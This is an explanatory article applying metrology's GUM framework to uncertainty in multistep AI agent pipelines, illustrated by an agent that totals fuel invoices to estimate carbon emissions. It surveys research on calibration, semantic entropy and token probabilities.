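# Propagating uncertainty through multistep AI agent pipelines

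## Measurement uncertainty and multistep agents: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as searching files, calling software tools or running code, and reading the results. Most tasks worth giving to an agent take several steps, and later steps use the results of earlier ones. Measurement uncertainty is a number reported with a measured value that shows how wide a range of other values the evidence also allows. Metrology, the science of measurement, has rules for carrying this uncertainty forward when one result is used to calculate the next, but agents often pass on the value without its uncertainty.

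Suppose a firm asks an agent to calculate how much carbon dioxide its vehicles emitted last year. The agent searches the firm's records for fuel invoices, extracts the litres bought from each, looks up an emission factor (the mass of carbon dioxide released by burning one litre), and multiplies the total litres by that factor. One invoice is a poor scan, and a digit in the litres column could be a 1 or a 7. A clerk might pencil a question mark beside it, but the agent has to fill the field, so it enters the likelier reading. The table does not record the doubt, so the later steps process this number in the same way as those from the clean invoices. The firm gets a single figure for the year, with no sign that part of it rests on a guess.

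*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of how agents fail on long tasks, describes this pattern as "history error accumulation". Later steps reuse an incorrect intermediate table or value as if it were correct, so the output is internally consistent but wrong. This consistency makes the error hard to catch, because a reviewer who checks the emissions agent's multiplication will find nothing wrong. Confidence scores can miss the error too. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, point out that existing methods typically judge an agent by its final action, while the damage may come from an unreliable choice much earlier. The emissions agent's final action is a multiplication, which it can do with near certainty.

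### What an agent pipeline is

In an agent pipeline, one or more language models and tools carry out a task in several steps, and later steps use the outputs of earlier ones. The full record of one run is its trajectory. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines a trajectory as a series of turns, each with an action, an observation (such as a tool's output or a user's reply) and a state of the environment. The state includes the log so far and any databases that the agent can see only through its tools. When the emissions agent searches a folder for invoices, the search is the action and the list of files is the observation.

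A chain of measuring instruments is a natural comparison for a multistep agent. A thermocouple produces a voltage, an amplifier increases it, a converter turns it into digits, and software turns the digits into a temperature. An engineer can draw the chain before switching it on, and every reading goes through the same steps. Each step passes on a known kind of quantity, and a wrong reading doesn't make the amplifier noisier for later ones.

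An agent pipeline has little of this regularity. Its steps produce text and actions, and an action may change the files that the next step reads. The emissions agent may find nothing in one folder and try another, repeat an extraction that came back empty, or loop. Two runs of the same request can therefore take different steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) accordingly measures consistency in three ways: whether repeated runs of a task succeed or fail together, whether they take similar actions in a similar order, and whether they use similar amounts of computing and money.

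Each step also conditions on the record of earlier steps, including their mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this by planting errors in a model's history. More errors made the model less accurate at its hundredth turn, and larger models were no less affected. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the same study also showed that the effect disappears when the model reasons at length before it answers. The tasks were also very simple, a dictionary lookup and a running sum. But even a model that is immune to this effect will add up a wrong litres figure if it receives one, so independence between steps needs to be demonstrated for a given pipeline rather than assumed.

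Unlike an amplifier, an agent can look for better evidence, for example by asking the firm's accountant about the smudged digit or opening the matching delivery note. Oh and colleagues require any theory of agent uncertainty to allow uncertainty to shrink when the agent gathers information, as well as to spread.

### The GUM and why it exists

Laboratories were passing numbers to one another long before agents were. In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures, the highest authority in metrology, recognised that countries had no agreed way to express the uncertainty of a measurement. It asked the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) to address this. The bureau sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories, and 21 had replied by early 1979. Almost all wanted an international procedure, but they did not agree on which one. Experts from 11 laboratories then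 drew up a short recommendation in 1980, and international bodies expanded it into the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement, or GUM. This history comes from the foreword to the guide's core text, *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM).

The committee dates from 1997 and now has eight member organisations. BIPM's page *Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM)* describes its task as maintaining and promoting the GUM and a companion dictionary, the International Vocabulary of Metrology. Since 2017, the name GUM has covered a suite of documents. ISO published the newest part, a collection of worked examples, in July 2026 as *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2026).

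The GUM's founders wanted an uncertainty to be "transferable", meaning that anyone who uses a result in a further measurement can put its uncertainty directly into the new evaluation. Of the properties they wanted, this one matters most for pipelines. The litres figure from the bad scan fails this test because it comes with no uncertainty.

Klauenberg, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *The three most common needs for training on measurement uncertainty*, count more than 11,000 accredited calibration laboratories that must follow the guide when they state uncertainties on certificates. Another 65,000 accredited testing laboratories must at least estimate their uncertainties, but may use other guidance.

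Whether it covers a language model reading invoices is less settled. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), the introduction to the suite, allows that a measurement may be essentially computational, which does not rule this out. None of the twelve published or planned parts it lists deals with AI. The working group behind the GUM held a workshop on the subject in November 2025, and JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) lists as one takeaway that metrologists and AI researchers still need a shared terminology.

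### The vocabulary of measurement

The measurand is the quantity that someone intends to measure. The more accurate the measurement needs to be, the more precisely the measurand must be defined. JCGM gives the example of a steel bar about a metre long. "The length of the bar" is a sufficient definition for measuring it to the millimetre, but at the micrometre level the length depends on temperature and pressure, so the definition must state both. Similarly, "the firm's emissions last year" is incomplete if nobody has said whether leased vans count. A vague definition is itself a source of uncertainty, which reading invoices more carefully won't remove.

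The error of a result is its distance from the true value, while its uncertainty is the doubt the evidence leaves about that value. Nobody can know the error exactly, because nobody knows the true value exactly. Suppose the smudged digit really is a 1 and the agent wrote 1. The error is zero, but the uncertainty remains because the scan supported both readings. Even an agent that guesses well, and so has small errors, should tell the next step how much it was guessing.

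The GUM expresses uncertainty as a standard deviation, the usual statistical measure of spread, and calls it standard uncertainty. When a result comes from several inputs, as the emissions figure comes from litres and a factor, its combined standard uncertainty depends on the uncertainty of each input, how strongly each affects the result, and whether the inputs' errors are correlated. Multiplying the combined standard uncertainty by a coverage factor, typically between 2 and 3, gives the expanded uncertainty, which defines an interval meant to contain most of the plausible values. Managers and regulators usually want this interval, but the next step of a calculation uses the standard uncertainty. JCGM therefore requires anyone who reports an interval to state the coverage factor, so that others can divide the expanded uncertainty by it to recover the standard uncertainty.

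There are two ways to evaluate a standard uncertainty. A Type A evaluation uses statistics on repeated observations, such as running the extraction step twenty times on the same scan and measuring how much the litres figure varies. A Type B evaluation uses any other knowledge, such as a calibration certificate, a handbook or long experience. The emission factor needs a Type B evaluation because looking it up repeatedly in the same table adds no information, though whoever compiled the table may have published a range. The two types differ only in method. Both produce a standard deviation, and the GUM treats them the same way afterwards.

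They also do not correspond to the older division into random and systematic effects because, as JCGM notes, a random component in one measurement may become systematic in another that uses the first result as an input. In a pipeline, if the agent randomly miscopies the emission factor, the error shifts the result for every litre in the same direction, and adding more invoices does not average it out.

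Two limits of the scheme matter especially for agents. First, a Type A evaluation measures only variation across repeated observations. If the model misreads the smudge as a 7 in all twenty runs, the spread is zero but the figure is still wrong. In JCGM's terms, an unrecognised systematic effect contributes to the error but cannot be included in the uncertainty. Second, JCGM excludes blunders in recording or analysing data, saying that measures of uncertainty "are not intended to account for such mistakes." A human technician makes few of them, and a colleague can often spot the large ones. For an agent, blunders such as opening last year's folder or reading gallons as litres may be the main cause of failure.

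The remaining terms concern documentation. An uncertainty budget, as JCGM defines it, states a measurement's uncertainty, its components and how they were combined, so a reader can see where the uncertainty comes from. Metrological traceability links a result to a reference, such as the definition of a unit, through a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations, each of which adds some uncertainty. An agent's log may show which web page the emission factor came from and when, but in its vocabulary entry on metrological traceability, JCGM distinguishes that kind of history from a chain of comparisons with a reference. JCGM also warns that even a traceable result may contain mistakes.

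### Confidence, steps and whole runs

Standard uncertainty suits a number that may be somewhat off. It does not suit the question of whether the agent opened the right folder, which has a yes-or-no answer and calls for a probability. An agent's stated probabilities are calibrated if they match what happens: of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. (Metrologists use the word differently. For them, to calibrate an instrument is to compare it with a standard.)

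Calibration alone is not enough to act on. An agent that succeeds in 70% of its runs and reports 70% confidence after every one is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help identify the failed runs. For that, confidence has to be higher when the agent succeeds than when it fails. This is usually measured with AUROC, the probability that a random success gets a higher confidence than a random failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

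On the evidence so far, agents do badly at both. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three leading models of the time attempt 100 software tasks, then asked a second copy of each model to review the work and estimate the probability that it was correct. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77%, but only 22% of its work was correct. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the figures were 73% and 35%. AUROC for these reviews was between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates made before the work began scored slightly better, though the samples were too small to be conclusive. One possible reason is that plausible finished work reassures the reviewer, as a tidy emissions table could. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found GPT-5.1 agents overconfident on all five of its benchmarks.

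Training can make an agent's confidence more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small model for confidence estimates at each step that matched the outcome of the run. In a simulated household, the average gap between the model's confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model mostly learned which tasks it would fail. It had more trouble learning to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which is what the firm needs, since it has one task and wants to know whether this run went wrong.

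Step reliability is the probability that one step is right, and trajectory reliability is the probability that the whole run reaches its goal. The two can differ greatly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a familiar example in which every step must succeed, each has a 99% chance of success, and the steps are independent. A run of 69 steps is then more likely to fail than to succeed. Real runs can be more or less reliable than this. An agent may notice that a table came back empty and repeat the extraction, so the failed step does not affect the result. Or a first mistake may cause others. In 2,518 recorded trajectories that the paper cites, agents seldom noticed their mistakes, and many runs never recovered from the first one. Task difficulty could explain part of that pattern, since harder tasks produce both more first mistakes and more failed runs. Either way, step reliability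 is a poor guide to trajectory reliability unless one also knows what the agent does after an error.

### The order of the work

Estimating the uncertainty of the emissions figure starts with defining which vehicles, year and gases it covers. This definition is needed to list what might be wrong with the figure and quantify the uncertainty in each step, from the search for invoices to the choice of emission factor. The next task is to combine those uncertainties, accounting for any that share a cause. JCGM warns that omitting an important source of uncertainty or ignoring a dependence between inputs can lead to wrong decisions later.

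When the agent passes the number to another program or a person, it has to include the combined uncertainty. Someone then has to trace that uncertainty to a reference, such as a set of invoices that people have read and checked, since an uncertainty that the agent made up is of little use on its own. The checked cases can also be used to set guarantees, such as a limit on how often the stated range will miss the true value. The firm then decides whether to publish the figure, send someone to find the original of the smudged invoice, or give the whole job to an accountant.

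## Defining the result and listing the sources of uncertainty

### What the figure is meant to state

Suppose the emissions agent reports 135 tonnes of carbon dioxide for the year. That could be from the fuel the firm bought during the year or from the fuel its vehicles burned. The two amounts differ if the tanks were fuller at the start of the year than at the end, or if drivers paid for some fuel themselves. Invoices only show what the firm bought, so if the firm wants to know what its vehicles burned, the figure will be somewhat off even if the agent reads every invoice perfectly.

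According to GUM-6, the part of JCGM's guide on building measurement models, the right definition of a measurand depends on what the result is for. For example, a machined piston is never perfectly round, so it has no single diameter. If the piston must fit inside a cylinder, the relevant diameter is that of the smallest circle that encloses its outline. For the cylinder, it is that of the largest circle that fits inside. A regulation or contract often settles the definition, and the firm's reporting rules may already say whether leased vans count. If so, the agent's instructions should include that rule. A usable definition might be "the carbon dioxide released by burning all fuel on invoices dated last year for the firm's owned and leased vehicles".

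A pipeline can produce categories and yes-or-no results as well as numbers. On the way to its total, the agent labels each invoice as petrol or diesel, and the firm may also want to know whether the run did its job. Each kind of result needs its own way of combining uncertainty. For numbers, the GUM combines standard deviations. A standard deviation makes no sense for "petrol" and "diesel", which have no distance between them, so the agent needs a probability for each label. The chance that a whole run succeeds depends on whether its steps tend to fail together and whether later steps can repair earlier failures.

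Success needs to be defined as carefully as a quantity. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 papers, defines the success of a run by its task instead of its steps, and notes that it may be impossible to judge a step until later in the run. If the agent opens the wrong folder, notices and leaves, one reviewer might call that a failed step and another a normal search. For the whole run, the firm could set a tolerance, such as counting the run as a success if the total is within 2% of what an accountant would get from the same records.

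### Writing the measurement model

A measurement model is the function that relates a result to its inputs. For the emissions figure, the basic version is

E = L₁F₁ + L₂F₂ + … + LₙFₙ

where each L is the litres on one invoice and each F is the emission factor for that invoice's fuel.

This assumes that the agent has every invoice, that they all belong to the right year, and that it has read them correctly. JCGM recommends starting with such an idealised model, looking for effects that disturb the actual measurement, and adding terms for them. Finally, the modeller checks whether the extended model is adequate and may have to return to an earlier step. JCGM considers finding the effects one of the hardest parts of modelling and offers a checklist of fifteen areas to consider. Several have counterparts in an agent pipeline. A search that returns only some of the invoices is a sampling problem,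 and an update to the language model behind the agent could cause drift.

JCGM, for example, models the length of a piece of string. Someone lays a steel tape beside the string and reads off a number, but the model has ten inputs, including corrections for stretching of the tape, shrinking of the string, frayed ends and mistakes in reading the scale. The best estimate for most of these corrections is zero, but the model includes them because they may not be exactly zero.

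Such terms can add substantial uncertainty. Laboratories test how much cadmium leaches out of ceramic dishes, and one of JCGM's models for this test includes a temperature factor with a best estimate of exactly 1. Multiplying by this factor doesn't change the reported amount of cadmium, but the factor's relative standard uncertainty of 6% raises the result's combined relative standard uncertainty from about 7.7% to 9.7%.

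The emissions model needs at least one extra term of this kind, for invoices that the agent never found:

E = L₁F₁ + L₂F₂ + … + LₙFₙ + M

Missing invoices can only make the total too low, so the best estimate of M is above zero. In the string example, a bend in the tape can likewise only shorten the tape's effective length, so JCGM gives that correction a non-zero estimate. If tests show that the agent usually misses about 3% of the fuel, the firm should add that 3% to the total. JCGM calls it scientifically unsound to leave out a known correction and widen the uncertainty instead.

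### Steps with no written function

The emissions model was easy to write because the relation between litres, factors and carbon dioxide is the same whoever reads the invoices. The step that turns a scanned invoice into a number of litres is much harder to model. The GUM's standard method requires knowing how much a result changes when each input changes slightly. A language model is a mathematical function, but it has so many parameters that nobody can tell from them how a smudge on the invoice affects the answer.

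JCGM has a way to handle processes like this. The ash content of coal depends on the temperature at which a laboratory burns the sample, but the chemistry is too complex for a formula, so the laboratory repeats the test on samples of the same coal over several days and reports the spread of the results with the final value. To look for a consistent bias, it can test a reference material with a certified ash content. A firm could similarly run the extraction step on a few hundred invoices that people have already read, and record how often it gets the litres wrong and by how much. JCGM also accepts models that consist wholly or partly of an algorithm, so the lack of a formula doesn't rule out a language-model step.

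However, these tests measure the errors without explaining them, so it is hard to know when the results stop applying. JCGM limits a model to the range of conditions in which it was developed and checked. A coal laboratory can state its range of temperatures, but it is less clear how to state a range for invoices, since a new supplier's layout or a handwritten correction might make no difference or might ruin the extraction.

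Uncertainty is harder to estimate when an agent chooses its own path. The coal laboratory follows the same procedure every time, so last month's spread can help estimate the uncertainty in today's test. But an agent that finds an invoice with no litres on it might divide the amount paid by an average pump price. That is a different way of measuring the fuel, with different inputs and probably a larger uncertainty. JCGM recognises that one measurand can have several models, depending on how someone measures it, but offers little guidance for a program that may change its method halfway through a folder. It asks users to examine their choice of model if it could noticeably affect the result, but adds that being aware of the issue is often the main thing.

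Developers can restrict the agent to methods they have tested, or make it record which method produced each litres figure so that each method can have its own measurement model. Otherwise, they have to test the whole pipeline on tasks with known answers. A firm with thousands of old invoices can test the extraction step thoroughly, but it may have only five or ten past years with a reliable total for testing the whole pipeline. Many agent tasks, such as fixing a software bug, have no measurement model because the result isn't a quantity. For these, developers can estimate only the probability of success.

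### Learned classifiers

Metrologists have made more progress with a simpler kind of learned model, the classifier, which assigns each input to a category. In *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) describe an approach developed at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute. They think the GUM can in principle handle any learned model that outputs a number, but it does not cover categories. In the International Vocabulary of Metrology, a category such as a colour or country code is a "nominal property", and the term "measurement" does not apply to it. JCGM is discussing a chapter on nominal properties for the next edition.

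One part of the GUM does deal with categories. In conformity assessment, a laboratory might compare the mercury in a water sample with a limit and report the probability that the sample complies. But the rule that sorts the samples is written down in advance, whereas a classifier learns its rule from examples, which adds further uncertainty. Bilson and colleagues list five sources:

- errors in the training data
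- inputs that don't contain enough information to settle the category
- the choice of model
- the values of the model's parameters
- errors in the new data that the model has to classify

A firm that rents a language model can examine its own scans, but it usually can't inspect the training data or retrain the model to see how much the answers change. Lin and colleagues describe a related difficulty in measuring a model's lack of knowledge. The usual method is to compare many versions of the model that are all plausible given the training data, and see how much they disagree. A deployed language model is a single version, so applying this method to it gives zero uncertainty from missing knowledge.

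In the NPL approach, the classifier outputs a probability for every category instead of one label. The next step should receive the full list of probabilities, because it can almost never recover them from a single summary score. Bilson and colleagues compare seven such scores. In one of their examples, a classifier gives its top category 50% and divides the rest equally among five others. In another, the top category also gets 50%, but one other category gets 46%. One of the seven scores is 0.60 in both cases, while entropy, the most common score in machine learning, is 0.84 in the first and 0.50 in the second.

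With that list, the next step can calculate a number and its uncertainty. Suppose an invoice for 1,000 litres has a faint fuel label, and the agent gives diesel an 80% probability and petrol 20%. A litre of diesel releases about 2.7 kg of carbon dioxide and a litre of petrol about 2.3 kg, so the emissions are either 2,700 or 2,300 kg. The expected value is 0.8 × 2,700 + 0.2 × 2,300 = 2,620 kg. Its variance (the square of the standard uncertainty) is the average variance within each category plus the variance between the categories' values. If each emission factor has a standard uncertainty of 1%, the factors alone would give a standard uncertainty of about 26 kg, and the doubt about the label alone would give 160 kg. The combined standard uncertainty is 162 kg, so a more precise emission factor would barely reduce it.

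The result, 2,620 kg with a standard uncertainty of 162 kg, is correct but easy to misread, because the true value is close to either 2,700 or 2,300 kg and is almost certainly not 2,620 kg. Bilson and colleagues suggest a more general method. Drawing categories at random according to their probabilities and repeating the calculation many times would show a peak near each of the two values.

All of this relies on the probabilities being good, and in one of the NPL case studies they got much worse from one year to the next. The team trained a classifier on satellite images from 2020 to tell forest, cropland, grassland and settlements apart in part of Scotland. Their method explicitly modelled four of the five sources of uncertainty. The classifier mislabelled 1.2% of other pixels from 2020 and 5.7% of pixels from the same area in 2021. The score for its probabilities went from 0.08 to 0.57,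 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than knowing how common each type of land is. The classifier became less certain in 2021, but such a poor score with so few errors suggests that it was very confident in many of its mistakes. An invoice reader tested on last year's suppliers could have the same problem.

### Treating a whole AI system as a measurement chain

In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) apply metrology to a complete medical system. The system has four layers: a core of fixed clinical rules, an AI assistant that checks the rules' output against the patient's circumstances, a series of increasingly capable models for doubtful cases, and human reviewers. They consider the GUM's treatment of multistage measurements a natural fit for this design. They propose three metrics for each layer and four for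 the whole system, including the share of clinical scenarios that the rules cover, how current the patient's data are, and how often reviewers change the AI's output.

The paper, however, has no measurement model, meaning a function that relates its sixteen metrics to whether a recommendation is right, so a combined uncertainty can't be calculated from them. Adding the metrics up wouldn't work either, because one is a time per case, another is a cost and many are proportions. Zabolotnii and colleagues describe the system as measuring the patient's state, but they don't define a specific measurand. They present the metrics as a starting point for later testing, and some would help in listing sources of uncertainty. Out-of-date patient data, for instance, is the same kind of problem as an out-of-date emission factor. But a firm that knew 95% of its figures had a complete evidence trail still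 wouldn't know whether its 135 tonnes might really be 150.

### The budget for the fuel example

Suppose the firm has 100 invoices totalling 50,000 litres, nearly all diesel. At 2.7 kg per litre, that makes 135 tonnes. The figure on the smudged invoice could be 140 or 740 litres. The table below starts an uncertainty budget, with invented figures.

| Source | Example | Kind | Effect on the total |
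|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong document | The agent counts a 500-litre invoice twice | Discrete mistake | 1.4 tonnes if it happens |
| Misread litres | The agent reads 140 as 740 | Discrete mistake | 1.6 tonnes if it happens |
| Wrong fuel type | The agent labels 500 litres of petrol as diesel | Discrete mistake | 0.2 tonnes if it happens |
| Emission factor | The published value has a standard uncertainty of 1% | Continuous | 1.4 tonnes (standard uncertainty) |
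| Arithmetic | The agent includes a subtotal in the sum | Discrete mistake | Up to 135 tonnes if it happens |

Only the emission factor looks like an entry in an ordinary laboratory budget, with a single standard uncertainty that can be combined with others. Each discrete mistake needs two figures, the size of the shift and the probability that it happens, and the probability has to come from tests of the agent. The mistakes also vary widely in size. A duplicate invoice adds 1.4 tonnes, but if the agent opens the folder for the wrong year, every litre in the total is wrong.

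The rows can also share causes. JCGM suggests rewriting a model so that a quantity that affects several inputs appears only once, as its own input. The diesel factor is a simple case, because the agent can add up all the diesel and multiply the total by the factor once. Misreadings may need the same treatment. If the agent mistakes the price column for the litres column on one of a supplier's invoices, it will probably do so on all of them, so the supplier's layout should be an input.

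The uncertainty in the arithmetic row is the easiest to reduce. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), which proposes a way to rate language-model output in finance, recommends using code for anything that has a single correct answer. Numbers that nobody can trace to such a calculation should not appear in the output. Code can still introduce rounding errors. JCGM gives two mathematically identical formulas for the variance of a set of weighings, but on one set of seven weighings they lead to standard deviations of 0.27 and 18 micrograms, because the computer's rounding errors dominate the second result. Adding up litres is far less sensitive to rounding, but rounding between steps can still matter. If the published diesel factor is 2.68 and the lookup step passes on 2.7, the total rises by a tonne.

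Lin and colleagues instead sort the sources of agent uncertainty by cause. The five causes are ambiguity in the task, missing knowledge, unreliable tools and surroundings, errors that accumulate over a run, and errors that pass between agents. One row of the budget can have several of these causes. The agent may misread the litres because the scan is bad or because the model is poor at reading handwriting. A cleaner scan would fix only the first problem, so it helps to note the likely cause beside each row.

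Accumulated error usually shouldn't get its own row. Lin and colleagues give the example of an early parsing error that affects later steps. In the fuel budget, the equivalent is misreading the litres on an invoice. The measurement model already carries that mistake through to the total, so another row would count it twice. The exception is an early mistake that changes how the agent behaves later. For example, after reading 740 litres on one invoice, the agent might start "correcting" smaller figures on others. The multiplication in the measurement model doesn't capture that effect, so the budget has to treat the misreadings as dependent on one another.

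Errors that agents share are another form of dependence. A second agent might check the smudged scan and also read 740, but Lin and colleagues warn that agents with similar training may agree because they make the same mistakes. In a measurement model, this is a correlation between the two readings, so the second should reassure the firm less than an independent reading would.

The emission factor's uncertainty has no obvious place among the five causes, since the agent can look up the right number in the right table and still get one known only to within 1%. The fuel budget has no row for an ambiguous request, such as one that doesn't say whether to include the firm's leased vans. If those vans used 5,000 of the 50,000 litres, including or excluding them changes the total by 13.5 tonnes, about ten times the standard uncertainty from the emission factor. Lin and colleagues address this kind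 of uncertainty by asking the user what they meant.

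## Estimating the uncertainty of each step

The invented numbers in the fuel budget still need to be replaced with ones based on evidence. Some of that evidence has to come from outside the agent, from people who read the same invoices or from whoever published the emission factor. Other evidence can come from the agent itself: how much its answers vary between runs, the probabilities its model assigns to its own words, and the confidence it states when asked. This second kind is easier to collect, but it has done poorly in most tests on agents.

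### Hand-checked invoices

Suppose an accountant reads the litres on 40 of the firm's invoices and compares each figure with the agent's. The relative error on an invoice is the agent's figure minus the accountant's, divided by the accountant's. If these errors average about zero and have a standard deviation of 3%, the agent's figure for one invoice has a standard uncertainty of 3%. This is a Type A evaluation. An average error of 2% would be a bias, which the firm should correct. How much of the 3% remains in the yearly total depends on whether the errors on different invoices are independent.

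Forty cases are enough to estimate a standard deviation to within roughly 11% if the errors follow a bell curve, but misreadings usually don't. Thirty-nine perfect readings and one that is 19% off also give a standard deviation of 3%, which describes none of the 40 invoices well. If the sample included the smudged invoice and the agent read 140 litres as 740, that one error would raise the standard deviation to 68%.

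It is better to keep gross misreadings in their own row of the budget and use the 3% only for small errors, such as those the agent makes when it estimates litres from the amount paid. But 40 invoices provide little information about rare mistakes. An agent that badly misreads one invoice in 14 still has about a 5% chance of making no such mistake in 40. The accountant may make mistakes too, and the 40 errors don't show which of the other 60 invoices the agent got wrong.

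### Published tolerances

The emission factor needs a different approach because the firm has no better value to check it against. Suppose the published table gives a range of ±3.5% around the diesel factor but doesn't say how likely the values within it are. If the true value almost certainly lies within the range, and there is no information to the contrary, the rule from NIST, the US measurement institute, is to treat every value in the range as equally likely. The variance of this uniform distribution is a²/3, where a is half the width of the range, so the standard uncertainty is a/√3, which here is 3.5%/√3, or about 2%.

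This is a Type B evaluation. Its result replaces the 1% in the draft budget, so the factor now contributes 2.7 tonnes, instead of 1.4, to the uncertainty of the 135-tonne total. If values near the middle of the range are more likely than values near its ends, NIST's alternative is a triangular distribution, which gives a standard uncertainty of a/√6, or 1.4%. If the publisher meant the range as a 95% interval from a normal distribution, the standard uncertainty is 1.8%.

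A tolerance only helps if the agent has looked up the right row. If it uses petrol's 2.3 kg per litre for diesel, the result is 15% too low, and the published range doesn't account for that error. Similarly, a tool's stated accuracy only helps if the agent has used the tool correctly. According to *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), most methods for agents use uncertainty to decide whether to call a tool, and don't deal with errors in what the tool returns.

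When an input has no stated tolerance, the agent's own model is a poor way to estimate its uncertainty. Oh and colleagues tested this in customer-service tasks where a second language model played the customer. They compared the probabilities that the agent's model and the customer model assigned to the customer's messages, and the two distributions were clearly different. A separate model instructed to predict the next message often came closer to the customer model's distribution, so it may be possible to estimate this kind of uncertainty, but this would require another model.

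### Repeated runs and semantic entropy

Repeating the extraction step on the same scan is also a Type A evaluation. It shows how much the answer varies between runs but can't reveal an error common to all of them.

The spread also depends on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each word. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely word, so the litres figure barely varies, even though the scan is no clearer. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) points out that using the spread to measure doubt assumes, usually without stating it, that the share of runs that produce an answer equals the model's degree of belief in it.

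Repeated runs can give a good estimate of how often a step succeeds, but this may differ from the probability that a particular output is correct. If the model reads the scan correctly in 70% of runs, then 70% is the right confidence before a run. Once the model has written down a figure, the firm wants to know whether that figure is correct. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two can differ. Among questions where one sampled answer was wrong, the model's accuracy over many answers ranged from 0 to 1. The 70% is therefore more useful for deciding whether to run the step again than for deciding whether to accept the figure already in the table.

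Text adds a further problem, because two answers can differ in wording and mean the same thing. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the answers by meaning before measuring how much they disagree. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose ten runs produce ten differently worded answers, of which eight mean 140 litres and two mean 740. Grouping the answers by meaning instead of wording lowers the entropy from 2.3 to 0.5, and would lower it to zero if all ten meant 140. Entropy over meanings works well for a fuel type or a supplier's name. A standard deviation is more useful for litres, since entropy doesn't reflect that 140 is closer to 141 than to 740.

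Semantic entropy is also a Type A evaluation, and like any other measure of spread, it misses errors that the samples share. Actions are harder to group than answers because, as Lin and colleagues note, whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences in the task. Comparing the wording of two search commands therefore isn't enough. Disagreement about actions may also be harmless. If the invoices are in two folders, the agent can start with either one. Oh and colleagues see no way to tell this variety from ignorance using the uncertainty alone.

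The compute required limits both methods. Taking five samples at each of 20 steps requires 100 generations, and computing semantic entropy also requires comparing the answers. Rerunning the whole task may be impossible if the agent sends emails or deletes files, because the second run would start from a different situation.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. Using these probabilities requires no extra computation, although many commercial providers don't reveal them. Suppose the model writes 740 as three separate digits, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.99 and 0.99, whose product is 0.59. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so a common alternative is the geometric mean, which here is 0.84. The same answer therefore looks either doubtful or fairly safe, depending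 on the formula.

Both numbers measure how likely the model was to write the digits 740, which also depends on formatting and word choice. They don't measure the probability that the invoice shows 740 litres. A model that has learned to read one supplier's price column as litres may give the wrong figure a probability of 0.99.

A simpler method, stated confidence, is to ask the model for the probability that its answer is right, either in the same reply or afterwards. This works with any model and takes little extra computation, but no theory explains why the number should be accurate.

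In the GUM's terms, both are Type B. But a laboratory normally bases a Type B evaluation on a certificate or a record of experience, and a raw confidence score has neither behind it. The firm can supply that record by checking cases. If the agent read 70 of 100 invoices correctly when it stated 90% confidence, the firm should use 70%. The evaluation is then Type A, and the stated confidence only sorts invoices into groups.

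### How these estimates fare in agents

Researchers developed most of these methods for single answers to single questions. With agents, they have mainly tested whether the scores predict the success of a whole run, because labels for individual steps are scarce. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and found step labels in only four. A score could therefore be accurate about its own step and still do badly in the tests below.

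Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared the main methods on five models, most of them small, and four datasets of multi-turn tasks with tools. One dataset came from the function-calling benchmark BFCL-v4, and the other three came from τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. Each model attempted each task once at zero temperature, and each method was judged by how well its scores predicted whether that run succeeded. For the methods that need repeated runs, each model made three more attempts at each task at a higher temperature.

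| Method | Extra runs | Mean AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Model's assessment of its own run | 0 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement between actions | 3 | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement between closing messages | 3 | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Agreement between outcomes, according to another model | 3 | 0.686 | 0.868 |

The means are inflated because they use whichever version of each method performed best for each combination of model and dataset, which a firm couldn't know in advance. This helps token probabilities most because they have the most versions. The judgement of outcomes has only one version, so its 0.686 is a fairer estimate. The samples were also small, with a typical margin of error of about 0.1 on each AUROC, so the differences between the top three methods mean little.

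Token probabilities were the least dependable. An agent's run has many turns, and the results depended on how the probabilities from each turn were combined. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecoms tasks, one score had an AUROC of 0.73 with one way of combining turns and 0.23 with another. An AUROC of 0.23 means that failed runs usually get higher confidence than successful ones. No way of combining turns worked everywhere. For GPT-4o mini, taking the least confident turn gave an AUROC of 0.72 on the shop tasks and 0.24 on the telecoms tasks. Of 240 results for token probabilities, 91 were below 0.5.

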